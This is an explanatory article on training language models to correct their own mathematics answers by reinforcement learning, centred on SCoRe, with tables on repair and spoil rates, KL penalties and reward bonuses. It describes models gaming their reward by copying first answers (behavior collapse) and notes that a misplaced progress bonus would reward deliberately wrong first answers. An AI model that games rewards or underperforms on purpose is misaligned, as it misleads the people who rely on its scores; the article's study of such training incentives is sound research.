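# Behavior collapse and reward shaping when language models are trained to correct their own answers

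## How two-attempt training works and how it is scored

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution computed from the text so far. Models often get mathematics problems wrong, but sometimes correct their answers when a user asks them to look again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model has no outside information about whether its first answer was right. Models often do it poorly. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to teach it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

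Most of the later experiments copy or challenge one method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning). Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and tested it on two Gemini models, one for mathematics and one for code.

### One training episode

An episode begins with a problem from a training set such as MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes a first attempt at a solution. A script then appends a fixed instruction, which in SCoRe's mathematics runs opens with "There might be an error in the solution above" and asks for a corrected rewrite. The instruction suggests a possible error, but it carries no information about correctness because it is the same whether the first attempt was right or wrong. The model then writes a second attempt,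 with the problem, its first attempt and the instruction as input. A checker compares each attempt's final answer with the reference answer and returns two rewards, r1 and r2, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

One of the published examples asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The first attempt multiplied 4 · 6 · 8 to get 192, but gave the remainder as 1 instead of 3. The second attempt replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3. The first attempt therefore scores r1 = 0 and the second scores r2 = 1.

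Only the training algorithm uses the checker's output. Researchers still grade the finished model against an answer key when they test it, but the model receives no information from the key and has to determine on its own whether its first answer needs correcting.

Correcting an answer without outside feedback is much harder than other tasks called self-correction, in which the model might read the output of failed software tests or be told that its answer was wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured the difference on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. When they used the answer key to stop revision as soon as an answer was right, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, accuracy fell from the same 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of revision. With the key, the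 model never revises a right answer, so accuracy can't fall.

### Scoring two attempts

Papers in this area report accuracy at the first attempt, accuracy at the second, and the change from first to second, called the net correction gain and written Δ. Δ equals the percentage of problems whose answers go from wrong to right minus the percentage whose answers go from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues report results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems before any training in self-correction. The model got 52.6% right at the first attempt. At the second, 4.6% of all answers went from wrong to right and 15.8% went from right to wrong, so accuracy fell to 41.4% and Δ was −11.2 points.

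| | Right at second attempt | Wrong at second attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first attempt | 184 | 79 | 263 |
| Wrong at first attempt | 23 | 214 | 237 |
| Total | 207 | 293 | 500 |

The 4.6% and the 15.8% are shares of all 500 problems. Dividing by the row totals instead gives the rates at which the model repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones. Gemini repaired 23 of 237 wrong answers, a repair rate of 9.7%, and spoiled 79 of 263 right ones, a spoil rate of 30.0%. The two kinds of percentage are easy to confuse. The SCoRe paper presents the 15.8% as the proportion of correct answers that the model changed, but that proportion is 30.0%. It also gives the base model's repair rate as 9.5%, slightly below the 9.7% its table implies.

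Rates matter because the same rates can produce a gain or a loss, depending on where the model starts. Write A1 and A2 for the two accuracies:

A2 = A1 × (1 − spoil rate) + (1 − A1) × repair rate

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived this identity and measured both rates on eleven models (they call the repair rate the Critique Score, and one minus the spoil rate the Confidence Level). It follows from the identity that the second attempt helps only if A1 is below a break-even point, repair rate ÷ (repair rate + spoil rate). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 Turbo repaired 23.9% of its errors and spoiled 3.2% of its right answers, which puts its break-even point at 88%. It started above that, at 93.6%, and lost 1.5 points. Llama3-8B-Instruct spoiled more of its right answers, 8.3%, but it started at 71.0% and gained 7.1 points. With GPT-4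 Turbo's rates and Llama's starting accuracy, Δ would have been about +4.7. A worse first attempt leaves more errors to repair and fewer right answers to spoil, so it raises Δ even if revision has not improved, which is a problem when a model is trained to maximize Δ.

The break-even point is also the level that accuracy approaches over repeated rounds of revision if the two rates stay constant. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, by the same group (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shows that this holds whatever the starting accuracy. At untrained Gemini's rates, accuracy would fall to about 24%. Constant rates are a strong assumption, but the predicted curves fitted well when the group tested them over five rounds on other models. For Gemini, Kumar and colleagues report only that accuracy over ten attempts was noisy and never rose above that of the first.

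A Δ near zero can mean that the model repeated its first answers, or that it spoiled about as many right answers as it repaired wrong ones. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 revise its answers to the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark. Accuracy only fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, but the model had repaired its answers to 12.75% of all questions and spoiled 13.25%. To tell the two cases apart, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, track the answer change ratio, which is the share of problems where the second attempt gives a different final answer. For untrained Gemini, this ratio is at least 20.4%, the share of answers repaired plus the share spoiled, and it is higher if any wrong answers changed to other wrong answers. Training that drives the ratio towards zero produces behavior collapse, which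 Kumar and colleagues observed under plain reinforcement learning. A high ratio doesn't by itself show that the model corrects its answers well, because it counts spoiled answers along with repaired ones.

### What a prompt achieves without training

Gemini's large loss fits the finding that made the subject contentious. In 2023 Huang and colleagues prompted four models to criticize their own answers and then answer again, and accuracy after revision was generally lower, never higher. On GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, while Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%. Both models were tested on samples of 200 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little, but Llama-2's fall is far too large to be sampling noise. Rewording the request reduced some of the losses but didn't eliminate any. Huang and colleagues attributed the losses to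 the models' inability to judge whether their own reasoning was right.

Later work has narrowed that verdict. Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that asking again usually raised accuracy slightly, with some exceptions, such as GPT-4 Turbo. But prompts could not improve the repair rate and the spoil rate together. When Llama3-8B-Instruct was told to be confident in its answers, it spoiled fewer right answers (its average spoil rate over three benchmarks fell from 9.1% to 3.8%), but its repair rate halved, from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt that told it to look for errors raised the repair rate to 48.7% and the spoil rate to 32.2%.

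The newest evidence suggests that the success of self-correction depends on the task. Stav and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and found the largest gains on SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Such an assignment is hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. The gains on other benchmarks are less convincing. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rose from 16.5% to 23.5%, but it also changed just over half of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose because it had so few right answers at the start, so the gain is weak evidence that it recognized its mistakes. The study also didn't compare revision with using the same amount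 of computation to generate fresh answers. Huang and colleagues had shown why that comparison is needed when they took the majority vote of three GPT-3.5 answers, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5% without any revision.

Models not yet trained to self-correct differ widely in how much accuracy they lose on a second attempt. Gemini lost 11.2 points. On the same 500 MATH problems, Jiang and colleagues measured losses of 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 2.1 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, and a gain of 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The instructions also differed, so the models alone may not explain the gap. Either way, training has much more lost accuracy to recover in Gemini than in Qwen.

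### How a reward changes the model

The training algorithm in SCoRe is a policy gradient method called REINFORCE, in the form that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommend for language models. "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training. Let x be the input, y an answer that the model has sampled, π(y|x) the probability the model gave to that answer, and R its reward. The algorithm moves the weights, on average, in the direction

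E[ R × ∇ log π(y|x) ]

where E stands for the average over sampled answers and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction of change in the weights that makes y more likely. Each sampled answer thus gets a push in proportion to its reward. For a second attempt, x contains the problem, the first attempt and the instruction.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this rule pushes right answers up and does nothing with wrong ones, which makes for noisy learning. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b:

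E[ (R − b) × ∇ log π(y|x) ]

If the model is right 60% of the time and b is 0.6, a right answer now counts +0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. The expected update does not change, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Raising some means lowering others, so the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the model's own answers is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a constant. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) states that b must be independent of the sampled answer given the input. It can depend on the input in any way. A second attempt's input includes the first attempt, so r1 can serve as a baseline for the second attempt but not for the first, whose correctness it measures. Ahmadian and colleagues sample several answers to the same prompt and use the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. If one answer in four is right, it counts +1 and each wrong one counts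 −1/3.

Rewards alone can pull a model a long way from where it started. A KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who defined the underlying measure of distance between probability distributions) charges for the drift. The algorithm then maximizes

E[ r − β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

in which r is the checker's reward, π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before training, and β sets the price. In its main mathematics runs SCoRe uses β = 0.01 as the general setting. At that price, an answer that training has made a hundred times as likely as before costs 0.046, against a reward of 1 for being right, so the penalty is a light brake. A much larger β holds a model's answers near their original distribution, and nothing obliges a designer to use the same β for both attempts.

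With two attempts there is one more choice to make: whether the first attempt should get credit for what happens at the second. Reinforcement learning handles this with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which scales down rewards that arrive later. The first attempt's total, or return, is

G1 = r1 + γ × r2

and the second attempt's return is simply r2. Setting γ to 0 gives per-turn credit, where each attempt answers for its own reward alone. Any higher value gives cross-turn credit. The table shows what the first attempt earns, before any baseline, in each kind of episode.

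| Episode | r1 | r2 | First attempt's return, γ = 0 | First attempt's return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the discount factor γ is 1, a wrong first answer that the model then corrects receives as much credit as a right one that it then changes to a wrong one. When γ is 0, the wrong first answer receives no credit. In tasks with many turns, passing credit back to earlier turns is often indispensable because an early search or tool call may only prove useful at the end. Even mild discounting compounds over those turns. *ProCredit* (2026) calculates that at γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces the credit that earlier turns get from later rewards by 5%. In two-attempt training, the first answer already has its own reward, so there is less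 reason to pass back reward from the second.

Kumar and colleagues used γ = 0 in their main experiments. Jiang and colleagues do the same in PAG and describe it as crucial for stable training. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, went the other way with their method CoCoS, which computes one reward for the whole episode and uses it to reinforce both attempts. (They also write γ for a factor in that reward, but theirs weights the earlier attempt's score instead of discounting the later one's.)

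Under per-turn credit with γ = 0, a first answer is not rewarded for setting up a good second one, so the model has no direct incentive to do this. But because both attempts come from the same weights, an update that makes some second answer more likely can also shift first answers.

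## Fine-tuning and plain reinforcement learning both taught Gemini to leave its answers alone

Before settling on SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues tried two simpler ways of teaching Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its mathematics. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains to reproduce example texts. The other was reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct second attempt and did nothing else to encourage revision. The resulting models rarely changed their answers, except for one fine-tuned model that turned even more correct answers into wrong ones than it had before training.

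### Fine-tuning on examples of correction

Kumar and colleagues first had Gemini produce many two-attempt episodes on MATH problems. They built two datasets from these episodes, adapting an existing method for each.

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) was originally a method for single answers. In *STaR* (2022), a model writes step-by-step solutions to many problems, trains on the ones that reach the right answer, and repeats the process. For problems it gets wrong, it also sees the right answer and writes a solution that leads to it. Kumar and colleagues applied the same filter to whole episodes, keeping only those in which a wrong first attempt led to a right second one. They fine-tuned Gemini on these episodes and repeated the process, for three rounds in total. The filter throws away most of the data. On the test problems, only 4.6% of untrained Gemini's episodes would have passed it.

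Pair-SFT (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) gets around the shortage by creating artificial corrections. It pairs a wrong solution with a right solution to the same problem and presents the right one as a revision. Five wrong and five right solutions to one problem give 25 pairs. The idea comes from *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022). In that paper, a separate corrector model trains on pairs of similar texts where the later text scores higher, and the corrector's own outputs are then added to the pool of texts. Kumar and colleagues dropped the separate corrector and the growing pool, and trained a single model for one round.

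Neither dataset had any episodes with a right first answer, so the model had no examples of when to leave an answer alone. Kumar and colleagues therefore made an extended version of each dataset, adding pairs in which both answers were right. The table gives their results on the 500 test problems. The repair and spoil rates in the last two columns can be calculated from the other figures.

| Training data | First attempt | Second attempt | Δ (points) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Repair rate | Spoil rate |
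|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR plus right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT plus right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

STaR without right-to-right pairs made the model's revisions worse. The model repaired slightly more errors than before but spoiled over a third of its right answers. Every second attempt in its training data overturned the first, which might explain the damage, but the Pair-SFT data was just as one-sided and that model spoiled only 6.9% of its right answers. Kumar and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that each Pair-SFT "revision" was written without reference to the wrong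 attempt paired with it, so a model could learn to produce such revisions by solving the problem again. In the tests the model always picked its most probable next token, so solving a problem again would often give the same answer.

Pair-SFT's gain of 1.8 points is the best in the table, but it is weak evidence that the model learned to fix mistakes. Δ was 13.0 points higher than the untrained model's, with 12.2 of those points coming from spoiling fewer right answers and only 0.8 from repairing more wrong ones. The 1.8-point gain could also be due to chance. The model repaired 27 answers and spoiled 18, and 45 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 23% of the time.

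Adding right-to-right pairs to STaR cut the number of right answers the model changed to wrong ones from 98 to 11, but it also cut the number of wrong answers it corrected from 27 to 13. With the pairs added to Pair-SFT, none of the 500 problems went from wrong to right or from right to wrong, although the model may have exchanged some wrong answers for other wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the extra pairs biased the model too strongly against changing its answer. They tried only one extended dataset per method, so a smaller share of right-to-right pairs might have worked better.

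### How much of the text changes

A model that gets the same score twice may have rewritten its solutions or copied them. To tell which, Kumar and colleagues measured the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the first attempt into the second. They divided it by the combined length of both attempts. The resulting ratio is 0 when a solution is copied word for word and rises with the amount of rewriting.

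Before fine-tuning, Gemini sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution. The fine-tuned models were far more conservative and often changed nothing. The Pair-SFT model edited somewhat more than the STaR model, which was trained with right-to-right pairs. A STaR model trained without those pairs changed at least a quarter of its answers, counting only changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

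Fine-tuning probably encourages copying because it rewards the model for giving a high probability to each token of the example, and a correction often repeats most of the solution it corrects. In the remainder problem from the previous section, the two attempts differ only in the last few steps. A model that copied the first attempt would predict nearly all of the second one correctly and miss only those steps.

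Like the answer change ratio, edit distance doesn't show whether a change helps. The small edits are evidence of behavior collapse here because the table also shows few repairs.

### Mistakes the model no longer makes

Fine-tuning also has a weakness unrelated to copying. Its examples contain mistakes that the model made before training. Training changes which mistakes the model makes, so it may learn to correct old errors that it no longer makes and fail to correct new ones. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of mismatch distribution shift.

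Kumar and colleagues tested for it by giving the Pair-SFT model two kinds of first attempts to revise: "fixed" ones from the untrained model and "self-generated" ones from the model at that point in training. Over the course of training, the share of problems whose answers went from wrong to right rose on fixed attempts, for both training problems and new ones, but fell substantially on self-generated attempts. The model was still revising, because otherwise its corrections of fixed attempts should have declined too.

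Better first attempts can't explain much of the fall. They would leave fewer errors to repair, and possibly harder ones, but the finished Pair-SFT model got 52.4% right at the first attempt, against 52.6% before training.

In the same test, corrections carried over poorly to new problems, even with fixed first attempts. Kumar and colleagues plotted the share of problems corrected on two scales, one running up to about 40% for training problems and the other to about 10% for new ones. They found a further sign of poor transfer in Pair-SFT's edit distances, which differed between training problems and new ones. STaR's edit distance distributions looked similar for both.

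The experiments with code suggest the same thing. After Pair-SFT training on short Python tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of the faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs on HumanEval, a different set of coding problems, Δ fell from +3.0 points to −1.8. That drop amounts to only about eight of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the two tests differ in more than which model made the mistakes, so the result is suggestive at best.

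Fine-tuning on corrections does better by some other measures. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examines a blind spot in which models correct an error in a user's text but miss the same error in their own. Fine-tuning on examples of error correction reduced this gap by 76.0%, a much stronger result than any in the table above. But the gap only measures how models handle errors, so a model could close it entirely and still lose accuracy by changing answers that were right.

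### Rewarding only the second attempt

Reinforcement learning largely avoids distribution shift because the model writes new versions of both attempts throughout training, so it practices on its current mistakes. Researchers call this on-policy training. Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether it would also prevent collapse.

They rewarded Gemini for r2 alone and trained it only on its second attempts. Accuracy rose equally on both attempts, so Δ did not grow. They had expected it to grow because nothing in this set-up directly improved the first attempt. Gemini also soon became less likely to change its answer on the second attempt. Jiang and colleagues later ran plain two-attempt training on Qwen models and also saw the answer change ratio fall sharply.

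Rewarding only second attempts also improved first attempts, because the model uses the same weights for both and the task in both is to solve the problem correctly.

"Collapse" slightly overstates what happened. The published plot of how often the model gave a different answer covers roughly 20% to 40%, so new answers became much rarer but did not disappear. Some of the remaining changes may also be accidental, because the model drew its tokens at random from its full distribution during training, and two solutions sampled this way could differ even if it had no tendency to revise.

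### Two strategies with the same score

Kumar and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that a model can get a perfect score on the training problems in two ways. It can learn to correct its first answer, or it can learn to get the first answer right and then leave it unchanged. If only the second attempt counts, both strategies earn the full reward, so the reward does not favor either one. But the researchers argue that only learning to correct the first answer gives the model a method of correction it can use on new problems.

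If training adds up the rewards for both attempts, the direct strategy earns more than repair instead of tying with it. The table compares four hypothetical models, none of which ever changes a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Average reward, r2 only | Average reward, r1 + r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right at once | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Right on 60%, repairs every error | 60% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
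| Right on 80%, always copies | 80% | 80% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Right on 60%, repairs three errors in four | 60% | 90% | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The model in the last row ends with 90% of its answers right, and the one above it with 80%. The copier still has a higher sum, because it is rewarded twice for every right first answer it leaves alone. Even a flawless repairer only ties with it. It is reasonable to prefer a model that is right at once, since its user doesn't have to ask again. But a designer can't rely on this sum to teach a model to correct its answers.

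The explanation resembles a problem that researchers in meta-learning described in 2019. Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it learns to pick up a new one from a few examples. Suppose that each task provides some labeled pictures of one object and asks how far the object has turned in another picture. A network could use the labeled pictures to work out the object's reference position, as its designers intend. But it could also memorize the reference position of every training object and ignore the labeled pictures, which works perfectly until it meets an object it hasn't seen. The shortcut exists whenever a single function can solve all the training tasks without the examples. (Kumar and colleagues have this the wrong way round. They associate memorization with tasks that are "mutually exclusive", but those are the tasks that no single function can solve together, and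 they force the model to use the examples.)

In the comparison, the first attempt corresponds to the labeled pictures. It contains information that the model could use to find a better answer, but a model that already knows the answer doesn't need it. The comparison is imperfect because a memorizing network ignores its examples, whereas a collapsed model copies its first attempt. But both skip the analysis that their designers hoped to train.

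The two-solutions argument also has a gap. The two strategies earn equal reward only if the model can answer essentially every training problem, and Gemini's training accuracy in the published curves lies between about 50% and 60%. Too little repetition is unlikely to be the reason, since at SCoRe's settings of 3,000 steps with 512 samples each, every one of roughly 12,000 training problems would come up about 128 times. With around 40% of second attempts still wrong, a model that could repair even some of its errors would have earned more reward than one that copied them. So the argument shows that training need not end in self-correction, but it doesn't explain why the model moved towards copying while repair would still have earned more.

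Kumar and colleagues describe the two strategies as potentially "equally optimal" on the training set in the 2024 version of the paper, but write more cautiously in the 2025 conference version that they can "appear equally good". A model may also gain some general skill at mathematics while learning the direct strategy. That skill carries over to new problems, though memorized answers don't, so it is too strong to say that nothing from the direct strategy does. But the strategy doesn't teach the model how to deal with a wrong first answer.

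SCoRe makes the direct strategy harder to learn by keeping first attempts close to the base model's and later adding a reward bonus for second attempts that improve on the first.

### What copying is worth at the start

The collapse may have a more immediate cause, though this is an inference from the table and not an argument that Kumar and colleagues make. Untrained Gemini spoiled more answers than it repaired, so copying every first answer would have raised its second-attempt accuracy by 11.2 points without any improvement in mathematics.

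Repairing more wrong answers would have been harder for Gemini than always copying its first answers. To gain the same 11.2 points while still spoiling 30.0% of its right answers, it would have had to raise its repair rate from 9.7% to 33.3%. It could also have learned to judge which answers needed revision. If it had revised only the wrong ones, with no more skill than before, it would have gained 15.8 points and reached 57.2%, the most it could achieve without getting better at revision. Always copying gains 11.2 of those points without requiring the model to judge anything.

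After a right first answer, copying it earns a reward of 1 in a single episode, and revising it earns 0.70 on average. After a wrong first answer, copying earns 0 and revising earns about 0.10. A model that can't tell whether its first answer was right therefore does better by always copying. Samples in which it happened to repeat itself would receive more reward on average, so REINFORCE would make repetition more likely. As repetition spreads, the model makes fewer revisions and so has fewer successful corrections to learn from. Kumar and colleagues make a related point when they blame the rarity of new answers for poor exploration, meaning that the model no longer tries enough alternatives to find better ones.

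*MM-ReCoder* (2026) gives the same explanation for a different task, writing code to reproduce a chart, where the model tended to repeat its code. According to the paper, the base model was poor at self-correction, so once its first program ran, writing a different one had a negative expected gain.

The training curves complicate this account. If Gemini had gone from losing 11.2 points to losing none during the plotted part of training, Δ would have risen visibly, but Kumar and colleagues report that it did not. The curves also begin at around 50%, well above the 41.4% that the untrained model scored on the test problems. Either the recovery came before the first plotted point, or Gemini lost fewer points on the training problems to begin with, but the published results don't show which.

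The other complication is that the Qwen models also collapsed, even though copying offered them almost nothing at the start. Before training, they lost less than a point at the second attempt or even gained slightly. The identity from the previous section suggests why. At constant repair and spoil rates, Δ falls as first-attempt accuracy rises, so a model that starts near its break-even point will pass it as soon as training improves its first answers. After that, copying scores better than revising. On this view, copying was the better strategy for Gemini from the beginning but became so for Qwen only during training.

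### When the model lacks the skill beforehand

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model already does, it should teach little self-correction to a model that rarely corrects itself successfully. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this in Korean, where models are much worse at correcting mathematical errors than in English. Llama3.1-8B, for example, scored 34.7% on their correction test in Korean and 67.8% in English.

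They trained three models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same problem, and rewarded correct final answers and use of a prescribed format. They then gave each trained model 200 problems it had originally got wrong, 100 from the Korean version of GSM8K and 100 from the Korean version of MATH, along with the wrong solutions. The models genuinely corrected themselves in 2% to 10% of cases for five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and in 29% for the sixth, Qwen3-8B on MATH.

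The rates were much higher when Kim and colleagues adjusted about 100 neurons important for processing Korean before reinforcement learning. They did this using worked corrections that moved from English to a mixture of English and Korean, and then to Korean. The rates then reached 53% to 71% in five of the six cases, but Qwen3-8B on GSM8K only went from 2% to 4%. Kim and colleagues say this is because the model could solve most GSM8K problems without correction. That explanation is odd because the test contained only problems the model had failed.

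The low rates before preparation fit the idea that reward alone doesn't create a skill the models largely lack. The high rates afterwards are harder to interpret, because the preparation included examples of correction written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as well as practice in Korean. The models may have learned to correct from those examples rather than from the reinforcement learning that followed. The wrong solutions used in the test also came from the models before training, like the fixed attempts on which Pair-SFT seemed to do so well. Every first answer in the test was wrong, so the test doesn't measure how many right answers the models would have changed to wrong ones.

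## SCoRe: a constrained first attempt, then a bonus for improvement

SCoRe uses the same two-attempt episodes as the plain reinforcement-learning run that collapsed, but divides training into two stages. Stage I rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep first attempts close to those of the model before this training. Stage II rewards both attempts, drops the strong penalty, and adds a bonus for second attempts that improve on the first. Kumar and colleagues intended Stage I to get the model to revise its answers, and Stage II to preserve this behavior while also improving its first answers.

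### Stage I: holding the first attempt in place

In Stage I, training maximizes

E[ r2 − β2 × KL1 ]

where KL1 measures how far the model's distribution over first attempts has moved from the base model's. The price β2 is 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. The general penalty, with its much lower price β1 = 0.01, still applies to both attempts, although the formula omits it. At β2 = 0.1, a first attempt that training has made a hundred times as likely as before costs 0.46, which is ten times what the general penalty charges. At 0.25 it costs 1.15, more than a right answer earns.

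First attempts earn no reward in this stage, so under per-turn credit the penalties are their only direct training signal. The penalties counteract the drift that second-attempt updates cause through the shared weights. Kumar and colleagues mention that β2 can also change during training to keep the penalty in proportion to the second attempt's objective.

Stage I and the plain run both rewarded r2 alone, and they differed mainly in Stage I's extra penalty on first attempts. With that penalty, the model kept changing its answers instead of collapsing, and Δ on the training problems became much larger.

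Kumar and colleagues explain this as "decoupling" the two attempts. The base model tends to make them alike. Stage I teaches it to produce good second attempts that differ from its first ones, which gives Stage II more to learn from. They acknowledge that the constraint may look counterproductive, because a first attempt with fewer mistakes should lead to a better second one.

A simple example suggests why the constraint might help anyway, by making it worthwhile to write a new answer at the second attempt. Suppose training improves the model's mathematics until it gets 60% of problems right when it starts afresh at the second attempt. If its first attempts have also risen to 60%, starting afresh scores no better on average than copying the first answer, but if the penalty has kept first attempts at the base model's 52.6%, starting afresh beats copying by 7.4 points.

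In this case Δ is +7.4 even though the model hasn't found any errors in its own work. It has only solved the problem better on the second attempt, and it might have done so on the first without the penalty. A large Δ at the end of Stage I is therefore weak evidence of self-correction.

The penalty also doesn't remove the early incentive to copy. Copying would have raised untrained Gemini's score by 11.2 points with or without a penalty on changes to its first attempts. The training curves show that the model didn't settle on copying in Stage I, but Kumar and colleagues don't discuss this incentive or how the model overcame it.

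### Stage II: rewarding both attempts

Stage II starts from the weights that Stage I produced. Both attempts now earn their correctness rewards, and only the general KL penalty remains, so first attempts are free to improve. Kumar and colleagues write the objective as a sum over the two attempts:

E[ r1 + r2 − β1 × (KL1 + KL2) ]

where KL2 is the corresponding measure for second attempts. They point out that this sum could still lead the model back to the direct strategy, so they add a progress bonus, α(r2 − r1), to the second attempt's reward, with α = 10.

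Because they use per-turn credit, training treats the two attempts separately. Before any baseline, the algorithm multiplies the update for each attempt by a different quantity:

First attempt: r1 − β1 × (its log-probability ratio)

Second attempt: r2 + α(r2 − r1) − β1 × (its log-probability ratio)

The log-probability ratio is the term log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) in the KL penalty introduced earlier. The first attempt's update does not include the bonus. If it did, a correct first answer would reduce the bonus available later, and the model could gain reward by answering badly at first.

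The settings were similar for the two tasks. For code, an answer counts as right if the program passes all of the problem's tests.

| Setting | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Training problems | MATH | MBPP (short Python tasks) |
| Training steps | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Batch size | 512 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |
| General KL penalty, β1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
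| Extra first-attempt penalty in Stage I, β2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Bonus multiplier, α | 10 | 10 |

In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues also trained the model to revise first attempts from the base model. They sampled the base model repeatedly on the training problems and stored its solutions for this purpose. This gave the model being trained a wider range of attempts to practice on. They found it especially useful when training data was scarce and in Stage II, when the model's own first attempts may have moved away from the base model's.

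Stored first attempts resemble the old mistakes in Pair-SFT's training data. Pair-SFT also used a fixed revision for each mistake, whereas here the current model writes a new second attempt each time and earns a reward for it. The stored mistakes can still differ from those the model now makes, so they are better as a supplement to its own first attempts than as a replacement.

Kumar and colleagues extended the method to three attempts on Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters. They split Stage I into two parts. The first part rewards the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to the base model. The second part rewards the third attempt while keeping the first two attempts close to the model produced by the first part. Stage II then rewards all three attempts, with a bonus for each change in correctness from one attempt to the next.

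### What the second attempt earns

With α = 10, the second attempt's reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward without bonus | Bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Kumar and colleagues say the bonus emphasizes only changes that flip an answer's correctness, and heavily penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. They expect it to steer training away from the direct strategy.

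Average rewards seem to support this. In the earlier comparison of two hypothetical models, one was always right on the first attempt, and the other was right on 60% of problems and corrected every error on the second. With the bonus, the average reward for second attempts is 1.0 for the first model and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5.0 for the other, so correcting errors appears to be rewarded far more than being right from the start.

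By the time the model writes its second attempt, the first answer is already right or wrong, and the second attempt can't change that. With the bonus, a right second answer earns 11 after a wrong first answer, and a wrong one earns 0. After a right first answer, a right second answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −10. In both cases, a right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more without the bonus.

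### Why the bonus acts only as a weight

The equal differences suggest that the bonus has less effect than its rewards of 11 and −10 imply. The following derivation makes this precise. It is an inference from SCoRe's published reward and update rule, and Kumar and colleagues don't make this argument.

The second attempt's shaped reward can be rearranged:

r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 + α) r2 − α r1

Let s be everything the model sees when it writes its second attempt y2, which is the problem, its first attempt and the instruction. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the expected update for the second attempt is

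E[ ((1 + α) r2 − α r1) × ∇ log π(y2|s) ]

The first attempt is part of s, so r1 is a constant once s is given. The term −αr1 is therefore a baseline, with no effect on the expected update, and what remains is

(1 + α) × E[ r2 × ∇ log π(y2|s) ]

With α = 10, this is the update for plain correctness at the second attempt, multiplied by 11.

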